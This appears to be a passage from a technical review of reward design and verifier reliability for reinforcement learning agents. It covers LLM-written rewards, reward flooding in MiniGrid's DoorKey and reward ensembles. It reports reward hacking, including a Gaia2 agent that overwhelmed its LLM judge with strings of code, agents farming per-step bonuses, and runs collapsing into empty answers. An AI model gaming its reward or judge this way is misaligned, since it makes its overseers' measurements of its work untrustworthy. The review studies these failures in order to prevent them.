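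Noise weakened the reward signal. The model still improved with 5% noise, but with 15% and 30% it ended below its starting point. The last three verifiers did little or no harm. They often got the level of the score wrong but ranked explanations almost correctly, and the algorithm mainly uses the ranking.

The sign of a verifier's error can also mislead, as it did with the judge. The judge gave slightly low scores on the constructed test set, but it overrated the model's own explanations at the start of training (0.884 against a true 0.731). The result was still harmless, which the judge's low selection error predicted better than this overrating did.

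To compare the verifiers, the researchers fitted the formula

damage ≈ β × s × u,

where damage is the true reward lost relative to training with the exact verifier, s is selection error and u is the share of steps with a usable signal. The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so optimistic errors did about 2.3 times as much damage per unit of misranking that reached the model. The difference is hard to see in the raw results. The recall-only verifier and 15% noise have almost the same selection error and cost the model about the same amount, 0.18 and 0.19 to 0.22. But only half of the recall-only steps carried a signal, so each of them did more harm. The researchers also measured the selection errors for this fit after the original runs had finished, so on those runs the formula is a description and not a prediction.

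They then repeated the experiment with new training code, a second model (Phi-3.5-mini) and several technical variations. The sufficiency verifier again scored explanations too high, by 0.14 to 0.24. It reduced the true reward in all 10 new comparisons, by more than two standard errors in 7 of them. The four outcomes appeared again, and optimistic verifiers again did more damage per unit of misranking, though how much more was highly uncertain.

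The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier lowered performance by 0.218 in the original runs but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. A designer can therefore use the two numbers to rank verifiers by risk, but not to predict how much a flaw will lower performance.

The researchers also tried 14 real access policies. The two numbers were similar to those before, but the task was so easy that most training steps provided no signal, and none of the damage was distinguishable from zero.

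The experiments used language models of at most four billion parameters and only one kind of task, so it is unclear how much of this applies to control. The poor result for outcome-only checking also depends on the true objective, which in these experiments includes the reasons for a decision. In DoorKey, reaching the goal is the whole objective, so an outcome check can be exact.

### An agent that overwhelmed its judge

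Designers can test only the attempts they think of, and an agent in training may find others. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. The benchmark gives language model agents tasks on a simulated smartphone, such as updating contacts or answering a question from the user's calendar. The verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a correct sequence written by a person. It requires exact matches for items like email identifiers, uses a language model to judge free text, and checks the order and timing of the actions.

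The researchers built what they call unit tests for this verifier. They altered correct action sequences in ways known to keep them correct or make them incorrect, then checked that the verifier judged each one accordingly. A control designer could do the same with a recorded solution, for example by removing the step where the robot closes the fridge. Froger and colleagues note that such tests catch only anticipated behaviour and that the altered sequences may not resemble what a real agent does.

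They also labelled 450 real attempts by hand. The verifier matched 98% of the labels, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. A language model that judged the whole attempt from the same criteria matched only 72% of the labels, and only 53% of the attempts it accepted were correct. These figures imply that about 31% of the attempts were real successes, and that the full verifier accepted only one or two of the roughly 310 failures. Even this low false-positive rate would make more than three quarters of an agent's rewards false if the agent succeeded once in 1,000 attempts.

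When the researchers trained an agent with an early version of the verifier as its reward, the agent learned to exploit the verifier in search tasks, where the only action to check is the final message to the user. The agent filled this message with increasingly complex strings of code, which overwhelmed the judge, and the judge passed the message even though it contained no useful answer. The researchers added a second judgement of the message's style, independent of the task, and saw no further hacking of this kind in follow-up experiments.

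The exploit was in the one part of the verifier that relied on a model's judgement. A verifier made only of code would not have this weakness, but it can still become less reliable as the agent changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. A verifier that scores well on a fixed set of attempts may therefore do worse later in training.

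### Errors that arise without an attack

Some flaws do not lead to exploits. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied accepted errors that nobody had planted, using MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems. Each problem has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, rewarding one with the original tests and the other with the extra ones, and repeated this with five random seeds. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before collecting the results.

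The copy trained on the weak tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward. On new problems, scored with the extra tests, it did 0.20 points worse (upper 95% confidence limit: 0.75 points). The weak tests therefore made training look more successful than it was but did little measurable harm to the model's ability.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 cases in which the weak tests rewarded a program that the extra tests rejected. Only 47.6% of the programs were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, invalid test inputs, differences in convention or time limits. The estimate started at 68.8% and fell as the checking became more careful. The same problem arises in control, where Song and colleagues found faulty official robot checks.

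The share of rewards that were false did not grow during training, nor did it grow in 800-step runs with two other models. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Zhang concludes that the tests were rewarding existing mistakes and that the model was not learning to exploit the tests.

The flaws here were of a different kind from the one in the padding experiment, which would explain why the results seem to conflict. Padding was a single habit that raised the reward on every request. Each weak test suite accepted different wrong programs, so a model that learned one of them gained nothing on the other problems. A control agent usually trains on one task with one verifier, so any flaw is present in every episode. It also starts with few real successes to outweigh the false ones. For both reasons, a flawed verifier in sparse-reward control is closer to the padding case,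 although no study has tested this comparison directly.

Zhang also shows that a check that takes little compute can locate the weak points before training. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted well where false rewards would occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On problems where any program had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, 45.9% of rewards in training were false, compared with 2.1% on the others.

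The method works less well when successes are rare. If only four programs pass and none is wrong, the true share of false passes could still be as high as 60%. In a sparse control task, the untrained agent may produce no passing attempts, so the designer has to construct them.

### A test list for a control task

In a small grid world, the designer can test the verifier on every state. One DoorKey-8×8 layout has fewer than 16,000 combinations of the agent's position and direction, the key's position and the door's state. A program can run the verifier on all of them and compare the results with the environment's own check, much as Arunkumar and colleagues did with access rules. This comparison would expose the check with the two-cell tolerance.

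A simulated robot has too many states to test them all, so the designer has to choose which ones to test. Song and colleagues found defects in robot benchmarks with a method that others can copy. A language model reads the instruction and writes down what must be true for the task to be done. It separately describes what the code accepts, so that its reading of the task does not come from the code. It then looks for states where the two descriptions disagree, builds them in the simulator and runs the check. A second model sees only the instruction, pictures of the scene and the verdict, and decides whether the verdict is wrong. Of 568 proposed states, 183 produced the expected verdict, and review and the removal of duplicates left 61 defects in 49 tasks. The check accepted a failure in 40 of the defects and rejected a success in the other 21.

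Their examples, together with the failures described above, suggest what to build:

- Near-misses. For each condition in the instruction, stage an attempt that meets all the others and breaks only that one. In DoorKey, the agent might open the door and stop one cell before the goal.
- Transient states, such as a falling object or a toppling stack. Keep the simulation running after the verifier first reports success and see whether the result still holds.
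- Objects in odd places: on the rim of the bowl, under the shelf, still in the gripper, or in the right position only because the robot pushed the target towards them.
- Physics glitches, such as two objects stuck inside each other or a block forced through a table. Song and colleagues did not count states that they could create only by moving objects directly in the software. Someone testing a training reward should be stricter, because an agent that runs millions of steps may find a way to produce them. Random and extreme motor commands are a cheap way to look for such states.
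- Doing nothing, and doing too much. Run an idle agent from every starting state, then one that touches or moves everything in reach. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 5 of 10 training runs against a language model judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.
- Unusual successes. One official check rejected a robot that had picked up two bottles as instructed, because it had not brought them to the centre of the table. When an agent succeeds only 10 times in 10,000 episodes, every success that the verifier misses is a serious loss.

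Correcting a check can introduce new errors, for example by making it too strict. After repairing the benchmark checks, Song and colleagues confirmed that the new versions still accepted 1,233 expert episodes, and they kept the states that had exposed the 61 defects as a permanent test set. A designer can rerun both tests after every change to the verifier and add any new exploit found in training to the test set.

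## Writing, choosing and repairing a single dense reward

A language model can easily write fifty dense rewards instead of one, or revise its first after seeing how an agent trained on it behaved. The designer can train an agent on each version and keep the reward that works best. An ensemble therefore has to beat the best single reward from this search, which is a much higher standard than the model's first draft.

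*R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the strongest results for a single reward. Its system writes 80 reward functions for each task, trains a policy on each and returns the function whose policy did best. On six simulated robot tasks, these rewards beat the sparse reward, the benchmark designers' dense reward and the rewards from three other automated searches. When a robot arm had to open a cabinet, the benchmark's performance score was 0.00 with the sparse reward, 0.12 with the designers' dense reward, 0.38 with a reward from Eureka (an earlier search system) and 1.00 with the new system's reward.

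The measure that ranks the finished policies is not used to train them, like the separate success check in Faldor and colleagues' system, so the search can drop a reward function that an agent has hacked. But if the measure has a flaw, a search over 80 candidates has 80 chances to find a policy that benefits from it.

### Eureka's loop

Most of these searches build on Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues published in 2023. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, describe how it works:

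1. Generate. A language model reads the environment's source code and a description of the task, then writes a batch of reward functions in Python.
2. Train. The system trains a separate policy on each function.
3. Compare. A fitness function, which a person has supplied, scores each policy on the task itself.
4. Rewrite. The model receives the best function together with a summary of how training went, and writes a new batch.

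The summary in the last step tracks each component of the reward separately, so it can show problems that a single total would hide. In DoorKey, it might show that a bonus for holding the key kept growing while the reward for reaching the goal stayed at zero.

The loop takes a lot of compute because every candidate needs its own training run. Cardenoso and Caarls ran Eureka for five rounds of eight candidates, or 40 runs per search. A larger search usually finds a better reward. In Chang and colleagues' system, success at manipulating a pen with two robot hands rose from 39% after one round of 16 candidates to 90% after five rounds, but only to 92% after seven.

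More rounds do not always help Eureka. It passes on only the best function from the latest round, so one bad round can lose a good function from an earlier one. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, found that performance fell during the search on 23% of their nine robot tasks from NVIDIA's Isaac simulator. In three quarters of these cases, the model had changed only the numerical weights of the reward components. On one task it kept alternating between the same few settings.

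To remedy this, Chang and colleagues keep the five best functions from all rounds. They also prompt the language model in three different ways: to propose new kinds of reward terms, to make cautious repairs to the best function, and to combine two good functions. The search mostly looks for new terms in early rounds and mostly refines what it has found in later ones.

### Screening designs by their disagreement

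Yang and colleagues' system, URDP, tries to avoid wasted training runs. It separates the components of a reward function, such as a bonus for taking the key, from the weights that set how much each component pays. The language model samples K functions, and each component receives an uncertainty score:

U = 1 − (number of sampled functions with a matching component) / K

Two components match if they are more than 95% similar in wording or meaning. Suppose nine of ten sampled DoorKey reward functions give a bonus for taking the key and one penalises standing still. The key bonus then has an uncertainty of 0.1 and the penalty has 0.9. URDP uses these scores to find functions with the same components and drops the duplicates before training. It sets the weights by Bayesian optimisation, a numerical method that uses earlier results to choose the next values to try.

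URDP needed 33% to 72% as many training runs as Eureka to reach its best reward, depending on the benchmark. With the same number of runs, it averaged a 67.5% success rate on 20 tasks for two robot hands, compared with 46.6% for Eureka and 45.9% for rewards written by people.

Disagreement was a poor guide to which components were bad. When Yang and colleagues removed the most uncertain components from a reward for a robot hand, the policy got worse. These components were often ideas that human designers had not used. The paper therefore recommends tuning uncertain designs more, although its pseudocode divides the number of tuning steps by the uncertainty, which would give them fewer. Agreement doesn't prove that a component is good either, since a faulty component has an uncertainty of zero if all ten functions misread the door's state in the same way.

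*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) treats disagreement as a fault to repair. The language model writes alternatives for each uncertain component, and the system keeps the most consistent version. This step cut training iterations by 20%, but it could also remove the kind of unusual component that helped in URDP. The system then tunes each component separately, which makes flooding easy to overlook, because whether a per-step bonus is harmful depends on the reward for finishing.

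Mo reports 65.6% success on the 20 two-handed tasks, compared with 55.3% for Eureka. Mo's method and much of the wording closely match URDP's, so the two papers are weak independent evidence for each other. They also report different results for Eureka. On a scale where the sparse reward scores 0 and the human-written reward scores 1, Eureka averages 1.61 on the nine Isaac tasks in the URDP paper and 2.66 in Mo's. Reported gains over Eureka therefore depend heavily on who ran Eureka and how.

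### Searching without a given measure

All these systems need a fitness function that already measures the true objective. Cardenoso and Caarls' own system, LEARN-Opt, has the language model write one. The model writes three analysers from a description of the robot and the task, without the source code. Each analyser contains a program that measures the recorded behaviour of the trained policies and another that ranks them. Each analyser then votes for the reward function it ranks highest, and the majority vote decides. LEARN-Opt uses this ensemble of evaluators to choose a reward function, but trains each agent on a single one.

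The researchers ran ten complete searches for each of five tasks and tested the resulting rewards on new training seeds. On a task where a four-legged robot should run as fast as possible, the simulator's default reward gave a speed of 7.04. LEARN-Opt's best search reached 8.07, but its searches averaged 5.30. Its average search also did worse than the default reward on the other four tasks, as did Eureka's.

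A designer would therefore have to run several searches and keep the best. Cardenoso and Caarls chose the best one using metrics they had written themselves, which a designer without a metric could not do. When they gave the search such a metric, the average speed rose to 7.01 and the standard deviation between searches fell from 2.50 to 0.41. LEARN-Opt can find good rewards without being given a metric, but much less reliably.

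### Thirteen tasks and five kinds of reward

Wang and colleagues studied a cheaper procedure that needs between one and four calls to a language model and trains PPO agents on an ordinary processor. They tested it on nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated robot tasks and compared five conditions:

- No shaping: the agent trains on the environment's own reward.
- One-shot: Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, writes a reward function in one call.
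- Refined: the model writes a function and then revises it up to three times.
- Hand-written: a person designs the reward and tunes the size of its bonuses.
- Novelty: the agent earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, through a method called random network distillation.

Before each revision on a MiniGrid task, an agent trains for 500 episodes. The language model then receives its own reward code, the success rate, the mean reward, any automatic warnings and a list of common mistakes. Revisions stop if the success rate reaches 95%. A new agent then trains on the final reward function for 3,000 episodes.

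The table gives the success rate over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over 10 seeds. Success means completing the task, so an agent cannot raise these figures by collecting bonuses.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Hand-written | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 13.2% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% | 10.4% |
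| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% | 52.3% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% | 6.1% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% | 67.5% |
| FetchReach (robot arm) | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% | 6.5% |

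DoorKey-8×8 is the best case for a single dense reward. The agent almost never learned the task without shaping, but it solved the task completely with the hand-written reward and came close with the refined rewards. On KeyCorridor, the agent did far better with the refined rewards than with the hand-written one, though results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points between seeds.

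The unshaped agents did best on LavaGap and FourRooms. They already reached the goal fairly often, so they needed less guidance and a badly chosen bonus could distract them. No condition exceeded 1% on BlockedUnlockPickup or MultiRoom-N6, so a dense reward evidently does not make every sparse task learnable.

In the remaining two tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, simulated robots have to run. These tasks have no definition of success and already come with a dense reward. The language model's rewards gave slightly higher returns, but none of the differences Wang and colleagues tested was statistically significant.

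### How a small bonus floods the reward

The two recurring mistakes in the one-shot functions were reward flooding and misunderstanding the environment's interface, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions. Occasionally, a bonus was too small to influence learning. The interface errors disappeared from the accepted functions once the prompt documented the interface fully.

In the clearest case of flooding, a function for DoorKey-8×8 paid 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. With γ = 0.99, an agent that moved forward at every step forever would collect

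0.02 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.0.

DoorKey's limit of 640 steps reduces this total by less than 0.01.

An agent that finishes at step 30 receives 1 − 0.9 × 30/640 = 0.96 from the environment, which has a discounted value of 0.72 from the starting state. Even if all 30 steps earned the bonus, they would add only 0.52, so finishing is worth at most about 1.2, much less than walking forever. An agent walking in circles also has to turn, which earns nothing, but if a quarter of its steps are turns, it still collects about 1.5.

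The same calculation shows how small a bonus must be to keep finishing the better choice. For a bonus of b per step, walking forever is worth 100b and finishing at step 30 is worth about 0.72 + 26b, so the two are equal at b ≈ 0.0097. A bonus of 0.01 is therefore enough to make finishing the worse choice, even though the final reward is nearly 1.

The model repaired a milder case in one of the refined functions. Its first draft gave 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for opening the door, but it also gave 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. Success after 500 episodes was 29%. The next draft removed the per-step bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further to the right than before, which raised success to 67%. A third draft, with larger bonuses, reached 78%. The final function no longer rewarded progress and instead penalised the agent for staying in one place for more than 60 steps. An agent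 trained on it for the full 3,000 episodes succeeded 99% of the time.

### Warnings and false alarms

Three rules generate the automatic warnings:

- Possible reward hacking: the mean reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%.
- Weak shaping: the mean reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%.
- Plateau: after more than 1,000 episodes, the success rate is between 10% and 70% and has improved by less than 5 percentage points.

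The rule for detecting reward hacking cannot distinguish an exploit from partial progress. Suppose a function gives a reward of 0.3 for the key and 0.3 for the door. An agent that has learned both steps but has not yet found the goal earns 0.6 without succeeding, so the rule flags possible hacking. The model may then remove bonuses that were working.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules by removing them one at a time, with three seeds per test. Without the weak-shaping rule, success on DoorKey-8×8 fell from 93% to 64%. Without the hacking rule, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, which they attribute to false alarms.

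The test of removing the plateau rule is a reason to be cautious about both results. Removing the rule lowered success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 18%, but the rule needs more than 1,000 episodes, so it could not have issued a warning after 500. The drop must therefore be variation between runs, and the rise to 100% could be too. In other small reruns of the complete procedure on KeyCorridor, success ranged from 35% to 71%, well below the 86.7% in the main results.

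False alarms did clearer damage on the running tasks. These tasks have no success criterion, so the software recorded a success rate of zero while the mean reward was about 2,000. The hacking rule therefore issued a warning in every round, and the model kept removing useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checks whether returns fall or stagnate during the 500 trial episodes (200 on robots). The false alarms stopped, but the results did not improve reliably. On Hopper, training with the default reward for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 raised the return from 453 to 882, a far larger gain than any reward function produced.

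### What made the refined rewards better

The refined rewards could have benefited from extra training, extra attempts or better advice. Wang and colleagues tested these explanations with several variations of the procedure:

| Procedure | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One-shot, 4,500 training episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Revisions based on results alone | 68.6% | 11.5% |
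| Revisions based on results and the list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revisions with automatic warnings as well | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Best of three independent functions | 92.3% | 60.1% |

Extra training didn't help on DoorKey-8×8 but probably explains part of the gain on KeyCorridor. Telling the model only that its results were poor helped little or not at all. Most of the improvement came with the fixed list of common mistakes, such as per-step bonuses. The automatic warnings may have helped further, but 10 seeds were too few to tell.

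If most of the benefit comes from the list, giving it to the model before the first draft should work just as well. Wang and colleagues tested this with a fuller prompt containing the list and complete interface documentation. For each seed, they compared training on the first draft with training on its refined version. They also added two stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

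| Model | DoorKey-8×8, first draft | DoorKey-8×8, refined | KeyCorridor, first draft | KeyCorridor, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The correction is needed because six comparisons are more likely than one to produce a large difference by chance.

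This does not show that refinement has no effect. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four of the ten seeds improved and six stayed the same. The test uses only the seeds that changed. If refinement made no difference, all four would change in the same direction with probability 2/2⁴ = 0.125, and multiplying by six for the correction gives the paper's figure of 0.75. With only four changes, the test could not have found a significant effect, however large the changes were.

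The first drafts matter more to anyone considering an ensemble. With the fuller prompt, agents trained with DeepSeek V4 Pro's first reward function solved DoorKey-8×8 almost every time, which leaves an ensemble little room to raise the success rate. However, the language models may have seen MiniGrid's code during their own training, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar task.

Wang and colleagues also compared refinement with a small population search, using Haiku and the fuller prompt. The search wrote two functions, picked the better one, revised it twice and trained on the best of the four. It used as many model calls and training episodes as the maximum for refinement. The search reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for refinement. These differences were not significant either, so there is no clear evidence that diagnosing a faulty reward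 works better than trying a few and keeping the best.

### The choice of function and the training seed

The one-shot results on DoorKey-8×8 had a standard deviation of 47.3 percentage points, close to the largest possible for an average of 58.3%. Most functions must therefore have either nearly solved the task or failed almost completely. To find out whether the function or the randomness of training was responsible, Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five functions and five training seeds. They modelled the success rate for function i and seed j as

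yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall average, aᵢ is the effect of the function, bⱼ is the effect of the seed and eᵢⱼ is whatever remains. The function's share of the variance is then

Var(a) / [Var(a) + Var(b) + Var(e)].

On DoorKey-8×8, the reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation, with a 95% interval from 66% to 100%. The seed accounted for an estimated 0%, and the remaining 4% includes any interaction between function and seed. The interval is wide because the experiment included only five functions, but even at its lower end the function accounts for most of the variation. An agent that failed with a bad function would probably have failed with any seed.

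On KeyCorridor, the function's share was 50%, with an interval from 0% to 90%. Almost all the rest was unexplained and may come from functions that worked with some seeds and not with others. The function's share was smaller on the experiment's two robot tasks, at 19% on Reacher and 7% on Hopper, though these estimates were also very uncertain.

If success depends mainly on the function, it makes sense to write several and test them. Suppose that each one-shot function for DoorKey-8×8 either solves the task or fails, and that 58.3% of them solve it. The probability that at least one of three works is 1 − 0.417³ = 93%. Training on the best of three gave 92.3%, close to this prediction. On KeyCorridor, the same calculation gives 67%, compared with a measured 60.1%. A short trial may be less reliable for choosing a function there if success also depends on the seed.

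The reward functions cost very little to generate. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 466 model calls in the comparison of the three models cost $9.49 in total. Training takes more computing time, but in the best-of-three procedure each extra function needs only a 500-episode trial.

The variance split does not show that the functions should be combined, because the agent trained on a single function in every run. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when a good reward is combined with a flooded one. An average of the two would keep part of the flooded reward's per-step bonus, whereas choosing the best function discards the flooded one completely.

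## Combining several reward functions

Averaging a flooded reward function with sound ones can make it harmless. In the DoorKey-8×8 example above, one function gave 0.02 for every forward step, and any bonus above about 0.0097 made walking in circles more rewarding than finishing. Averaging this function with one that gives nothing for walking lowers the bonus to 0.01, which is still slightly too high. Averaging it with two such functions lowers the bonus to 0.0067, which makes finishing the better choice. This assumes that the agent still receives the environment's own reward in full.

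Averaging may not dilute a bonus enough if the bonus is large or several functions give it. Diluting a bonus of 0.05 would take five sound functions. If three out of five functions gave a bonus of 0.02, the average would be 0.012 and the agent would keep walking in circles.

### Building an ensemble

The designer first needs reward functions that fail in different ways. Sampling one prompt repeatedly is the easiest way to get variety, but every sample comes from the same task description and the same model. Using different prompts and different language models should give more variety.

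A language model asked for varied reward weights may still cover only part of the allowed range. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for varied sets of reward weights for the cooking game Overcooked, with each weight between 0 and 10. Its choices covered 83% of that range on average. Stratified sampling, which divides the range into equal parts and draws once from each, covered 97%.

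The functions then need a common scale. If one gives 0.2 for taking the key and another gives 100, the mean depends almost entirely on the second. Constant offsets matter too. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studies reward models, neural networks that learn to score a language model's output from people's choices between two responses. These choices determine only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so each reward model can add its own constant to both. A median or minimum across models would then depend on these arbitrary constants. The paper's solution is to train each model to keep the sum of the two scores close to zero. Reward code can have the same problem, for example if one function starts at 1 and subtracts for mistakes while another starts at 0 and adds for progress.

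A common remedy is to subtract each function's mean over a reference behaviour and divide by its standard deviation. An untrained agent is a poor reference in a sparse task. Suppose one function gives 0.3 for taking the key, which the agent does in 30% of episodes, and another gives 0.3 for opening the door, which it does once in 1,000 episodes. After rescaling, taking the key adds 2.2 and opening the door adds 31.6, so the second function dominates the combined average only because its event is rare. A designer who has one recorded solution can instead scale each function so that an idle episode scores 0 and the solution scores 1.

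The last choice is the aggregation rule. For K functions with scores R₁ to R_K, the usual options are:

- the mean, (R₁ + … + R_K)/K
- the median, or middle score
- the minimum
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement

Eisenstein and colleagues used one standard deviation of the scores as the penalty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the variance, multiplied by a coefficient λ.

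### Four runs under four rules

The table applies the rules to three functions already on a common scale. The standard deviation (SD) here is the square root of the average squared deviation from the mean.

| Run | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run | 0.8, 0.7, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Exploit of one function | 3.0, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
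| Exploit of all three | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Unusual honest run | 1.0, 0.9, 0.0 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Under the mean, the exploit of one function scores higher than the honest run, so a single large error is enough to mislead the agent. Under the other three rules, this exploit scores well below the honest run. The exploit of all three functions ranks first under every rule because its scores look like those of an excellent run.

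The unusual honest run shows that cautious ways of combining scores can penalise honest behaviour. In DoorKey, this might be a run in which the agent puts the key down after unlocking the door, while the third function gives credit only if the agent still holds the key at the end. The minimum gives this run 0, less than it gives the exploit of one function. Subtracting a standard deviation also removes most of the run's score. The median does best on these four runs, but an exploit that worked on any two of the three functions would also get a high median score.

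Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean has a similar threshold to taking the median. Suppose a share p of the functions gives an exploit a reward of M and the rest give it 0. The mean is pM and the standard deviation is M√(p(1 − p)), so the combined score is positive only if p is more than one half. Above one half, the penalty still reduces the score. For example, if two of three functions give M, the median is M but the penalised mean is only about 0.2M.

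A variance penalty is sensitive to the scale of the reward. Coste and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.5, which in the example gives the exploit of one function a score of 0.13 and the honest run 0.75. If the designer divides every score by ten, the variance shrinks by a factor of a hundred, and the exploit now scores higher than the honest run, 0.097 against 0.075. The designer must therefore retune λ whenever the scale changes. A penalty based on standard deviation avoids this problem because it shrinks in proportion to the scores.

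In control tasks, the designer must also decide whether to combine rewards at every step or once per episode. Suppose three functions each give a reward of 0.5 once: the first when the agent takes the key, the second when it opens the door and the third when it enters the second room. Each function's total for a complete run is 0.5. But at any step at least two of them give zero, so the median and the minimum are always zero and the agent gets no guidance. The mean is 0.17 at each of the three events. The minimum of the episode totals is 0.5, but the agent receives it only at the end, so the reward is sparse again. Coste and colleagues do not face this problem because their reward models score each complete response once.

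If the functions use the potential-based form, the designer can combine their potentials instead of their bonuses. In the example, suppose each potential rises from 0 to 0.5 at its own event and stays there until the episode ends. The median potential then rises when the agent opens the door, and the minimum when it enters the second room. A median or minimum of potentials is itself a potential, so Ng and colleagues' guarantee still applies and the best policy stays the same. Taking the minimum of the bonuses would break that guarantee, because the agent would receive the smallest gain for a step forward and the largest loss for a step back.

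### When the functions make the same mistakes

How much the mean reduces error depends on how strongly the functions' errors are correlated. Let the error of a function on some attempt be its score minus the attempt's true worth. Suppose each function's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ. The sum of the K errors contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, so the variance of the mean error is

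(1/K²) × [Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

If five reward functions each have an error variance of σ² and their errors are independent, averaging them reduces the variance to 0.2σ² and the standard deviation by 55%. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 0.68σ² and the standard deviation falls by only 18%. Adding more functions then hardly helps. Fifty functions still leave a variance of 0.608σ², and no number of functions can bring it below 0.6σ².

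We can split each function's error into a part that all the functions share and a part unique to that function. The correlation ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from the shared part, which might arise from an ambiguous sentence in the task description. Averaging shrinks only the unique parts.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of language models on public benchmarks and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. Models with a common origin did so more often, but a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so a designer who switches to better models may get fewer but less varied errors.

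A majority vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions and got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote sometimes missed a right answer that a member had given.

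These figures come from answers to test questions, so they don't provide a value of ρ for reward code. A designer can estimate ρ from the staged attempts described earlier, whose true worth is known, by scoring every attempt with each function and correlating the errors of each pair of functions. The estimate may be too low, because training pushes the agent towards attempts that the combined reward scores too highly, and several functions are often wrong together on those attempts.

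### What the convergence theorem assumes

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that averaging enough reward functions gives the same result as training on the true reward, under certain assumptions. Their setting is language model training that maximises

average reward − λ × KL,

where the KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. Here λ controls the strength of the penalty for moving away.

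The best solution multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(R/λ), where R is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Reward errors can therefore have large effects. If a reward function overrates an output by 0.5, training inflates that output's probability relative to correctly rated outputs by a factor of 1.6 at λ = 1 and 148 at λ = 0.1.

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the n functions are drawn independently from one distribution whose average equals the true reward for every output. Under these assumptions, the true performance reached by training on the mean approaches that reached by training on the true reward, and the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. The proof first shows that the gap is at most a constant times the typical error of the combined reward on the original model's outputs. Averaging then reduces this error to σ/√n,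 as in the variance formula with ρ = 0.

Repeated samples from one prompt can satisfy the independence assumption, because each is a separate draw from the same model, but they may still be wrong on average. If most samples contain the same error about the task, their mean converges to a reward that also contains it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave this systematic bias to future work. The theorem also does not cover ordinary control training, which usually has no penalty for moving away from the initial policy because there is little reason to stay close to an untrained one.

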